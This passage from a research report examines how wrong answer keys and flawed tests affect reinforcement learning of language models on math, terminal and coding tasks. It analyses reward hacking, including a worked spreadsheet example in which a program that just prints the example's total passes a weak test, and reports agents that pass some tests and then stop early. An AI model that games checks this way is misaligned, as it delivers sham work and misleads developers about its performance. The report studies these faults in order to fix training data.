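Some early results suggested that wrong answer keys do little harm. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single repeated problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching its score after training on 1,209 problems. They also trained on a larger set with randomly wrong keys, which still worked with 60% of the keys wrong, but with 90% wrong the model did worse than after training on a single problem.

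Another problem that worked well as the only training example had an inexact answer key. It asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the key is 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%.

Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the improvement, whether the model trained on one problem or the full set, came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Rewarding varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH-500 score by about 27 points. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the answer keys were right. A better test is to compare models trained on correct and faulty keys.

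### Keys copied from a model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on various mixtures of correct and wrong answer keys. The wrong keys came from a set of math problems whose keys were supposedly all wrong answers generated by the same model. An earlier team had trained the model on this set and reported a MATH-500 score within 5% of the score with correct keys. However, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were actually right, and removing them left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

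Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose, dropping 1.5% with 10% of the keys wrong and 9.8% with all of them wrong. (The paper gives these drops in percent but appears to mean percentage points.) With all the keys wrong, the drop on individual benchmarks ranged from 8.5% to 11.4% and was largest on AIME, a difficult competition.

The study concludes that no level of noise is safe. The steady decline supports this for moderate levels, since accuracy fell measurably even when 20% to 30% of the answer keys were wrong. The evidence at 10% is weaker because two years of AIME have only 60 problems, so one problem changes that score by 1.7 points.

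According to the study, earlier work found more robustness because many of its supposedly wrong answer keys were correct. This probably explains only part of the difference. If the loss were proportional to the share of wrong keys, correcting 16.4% of them would reduce the 9.0% loss on MATH-500 to about 7.5%, still well above the 5% the earlier team reported. Differences in training may account for the rest.

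Training on wrong answer keys also shortened the model's average answer to an AIME problem from 1,343 tokens (pieces of words) to 932. With several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, although it did better with a single attempt.

The study also tested errors that people had made in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a database query as its answer key. The researchers checked 600 of these tasks by hand and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower on a corrected test set. This drop is about as large as the one when every math answer key was wrong, so the same defect rate can lower scores by different amounts in different kinds of task.

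### Why random errors do less harm

In the pen problem from the start of this report, the correct answer is 17. If a random error changes the answer key to 406, probably no attempt will match it, so all attempts will fail and the model will learn nothing from the task. If an easy mistake changes the key to 18, attempts that make the same mistake earn reward and become more likely.

Wang and colleagues' model could still learn with 60% of the keys randomly wrong, partly because the other 40% consistently rewarded correct reasoning, while the wrong keys had no common pattern to learn. The model in the noisy-data study, by contrast, trained on its own wrong answers, which it could easily produce again, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys.

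Random keys can still reduce accuracy when no correct keys remain. When the noisy-data study replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model's accuracy fell to 6.7% to 27.8% below its level before training. The few rewards the model received presumably went to answers that matched the random keys by chance.

Random errors in the verifier's decisions have a similar effect. Suppose a task asks for a program that adds up a spreadsheet column, and the prompt includes an example file and its total. The model can try to write a working program, which succeeds 40% of the time, or write one that always prints the example's total. A sound test runs the program on other files, but a test with a fixed gap runs it only on the example file, so the program that always prints the example's total passes.

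| Verifier | Average reward for trying to solve the task | Average reward for printing the example's total |
|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sound test, with 40% of verdicts randomly reversed | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sound test, with 50% of verdicts randomly reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Test with only the example file | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With 40% of verdicts reversed, honest attempts still earn slightly more on average, so training still favours them, though more slowly. In general, if honest attempts succeed with probability $q$, and the verifier rewards a correct attempt with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, the difference between the two average rewards is

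$$[qt + (1-q)f] - f = q(t-f)$$

The honest approach has the advantage when $t$ is greater than $f$. This fits an earlier result, cited in the noisy-data study, in which a model improved greatly on MATH-500 even with 40% of its rewards randomly reversed.

The formula doesn't apply to the test with a fixed gap, because that test accepts one kind of wrong program every time. Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Five are honest, and two of those work. The other three print the example's total and also pass, so five of the eight attempts earn reward. Each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of +0.77, and each of the others gets −1.29. The honest attempts average −0.46, so training makes them less likely overall, even though two of them were correct.

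Zhang and colleagues, who audited SWE-Gym, cite two 2026 papers on this difference. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad and colleagues, found that whether GRPO learns under random noise depends on the gap between $t$ and $f$. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira and colleagues, studied systematic errors and found that false negatives mainly delayed learning, while false positives could stop it or make performance collapse.

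Methods designed for random errors may fail on systematic ones. The noisy-data study tried five modified versions of GRPO with half the math answer keys wrong. All scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none improved on ordinary GRPO with the same faulty keys by more than 2% on every benchmark. One of them, PGFC, adjusts rewards for a known error rate. The researchers gave it the true rate, but its correction assumes that errors are random.

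### Filtered and repaired terminal tasks

Most faults in terminal tasks, such as weak tests and leaked answers, are systematic. Yao and colleagues trained models on the roughly 3,500 TMAX tasks that passed their filter. For their 8-billion-parameter model, they also added a small penalty when the agent repeated an earlier command and got nearly the same output. They compared the results with those from training on 3,500 randomly chosen TMAX tasks.

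| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score on four terminal benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on random tasks | 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on filtered tasks with the penalty | 19.4 |

The random tasks produced 5.2 of the 6.9 points of improvement, although GPT-5.4 had judged about 64% of the whole collection faulty. The remaining 1.7 points can't all be credited to the filter. In a separate comparison, the repetition penalty noticeably improved the average score, so if the run on random tasks didn't use it, the filter probably contributed less than 1.7 points. The filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty too.

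The 1.7-point difference is also uncertain. The scores had standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points across three seeds (repetitions with different random choices). On one of the four benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Pro, the random tasks gave slightly better results.

Yao and colleagues also trained four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using mostly the same methods as TMAX's developers. They describe this as a test of data quality. On average, the improvement from reinforcement learning was 106% larger with the filtered tasks than with the full dataset on one benchmark, and 30% larger on another. However, they took the full-dataset scores from the developers' report instead of training those models again, and they ran the tasks on different infrastructure. The percentages also compare improvements rather than final scores. If a model improved by 2 points with the full dataset and 4 with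 the filtered tasks, the second improvement would be 100% larger, but the final scores would differ by only 2 points.

TMAX's developers also got better models from their repaired dataset. The improvement may have come from the repairs or from dropping 1,036 tasks.

The starting model also affects how much harm faulty tasks do. Yao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on TermiGen, where GPT-5.4 had judged only 10% of tasks clean. They gave partial reward for passing some of a task's tests. One version had first learned from about 13,600 examples covering a narrow range of skills. During reinforcement learning, its rewards and scores on similar tasks rose, but its scores on other benchmarks fell. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agent passing some tests and then stopping early.

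The other version had learned from 78,000 more varied examples. The same tasks and rewards improved its scores on other benchmarks. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a task has less need for shortcuts. In the spreadsheet example, a more capable model would have a higher $q$, so its honest attempts would earn more reward.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of faulty tests and difficulty more carefully in their experiments on SWE-Gym. They trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds per set. The original and audited sets had the same number of tasks the model had never solved in eight attempts, and nearly the same average pass rate. A third set replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with tasks the model sometimes solved. A fourth added tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches.

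| Training set | Tasks with tests that reject correct fixes | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | – | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 142 (28%) | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 97 (19%) | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | None known | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | None known | 62.6% | 57.3% |

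Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Each of the three runs on audited tasks had a higher average score across the benchmarks than any of the three runs on original tasks. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The original set was cleaner than SWE-Gym as a whole because Zhang and colleagues had removed duplicates, vague issues and many never-solved tasks. Training on unscreened data might therefore lower scores by more.

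Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no clear benefit, although many of them were faulty. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ. The 57 faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11% of the original set but less than 1% of these groups, while the 85 faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5%. A pass-rate filter therefore keeps the faulty tasks that influence training most.

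One of these is the pandas task whose test requires the exact wording of a warning. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two used the required wording and earned reward. Four others failed only because their wording differed, so training treats them like patches that did nothing.

To see how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues disabled the faulty checks in 20 tasks and reran the tests on patches that had earned no reward. 30% passed. On another task, from the `moto` library, 30 of 40 attempts made the change requested in the issue but earned no reward. The only rewarded attempt also added a feature that wasn't in the issue.

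The harm from false negatives appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 development tasks, the models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. Those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. The benchmark scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint on the development tasks, so they leave out most of this decline. The math model trained entirely on wrong keys also got worse after peaking at about 200 steps.

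The SWE-Gym results don't show exactly why the audited tasks were better. Those tasks caused fewer wrong rewards, but the audit also replaced never-solved tasks whose tests rejected correct work with hard tasks that the model could learn to solve. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

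Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from reducing false positives. They added 493 tests to 143 of the 512 audited tasks, and the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been earning reward. The model's scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between seeds.

The model barely adapted to the new tests. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than with the old tests, but most of that drop came from stricter grading of similar patches. In two of the runs, the model passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model that had trained without them. The benchmarks' tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model could write fewer wrong patches without scoring higher.

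Rajan cites another null result, from a preregistered experiment that used GRPO on the MBPP programming exercises to find out whether leaky tests harm training. The difference in held-out performance was 0.20 points. An experiment like the one on SWE-Gym couldn't detect such a small effect, because the SWE-Gym scores had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points between seeds.

Other experiments did find a benefit from better tests. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which tests with fewer errors improved reinforcement learning on contest problems. They also cite *Arctic-SWE*, which reports better held-out results after strengthening the tests of 4,889 repository tasks. That was a larger intervention than Zhang and colleagues' own, but *Arctic-SWE* trained only one model on each version of the data, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

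False positives may do little harm if the wrong behaviour is no easier to produce than the correct one. With the old SWE-Gym tests, the share of passing patches that the new tests would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training. In the spreadsheet example, by contrast, one simple trick always earns reward, so training quickly makes it more common.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes tests that miss duplicate payment requests. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, an agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers after a dinner. An agent that sends one of the requests twice still passes the tests and earns the same full reward as an agent that sends exactly three. Training on this reward wouldn't encourage duplicates, but it wouldn't correct an agent that already sent them. Abrich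 added a check on the number of requests, which rejected the duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.
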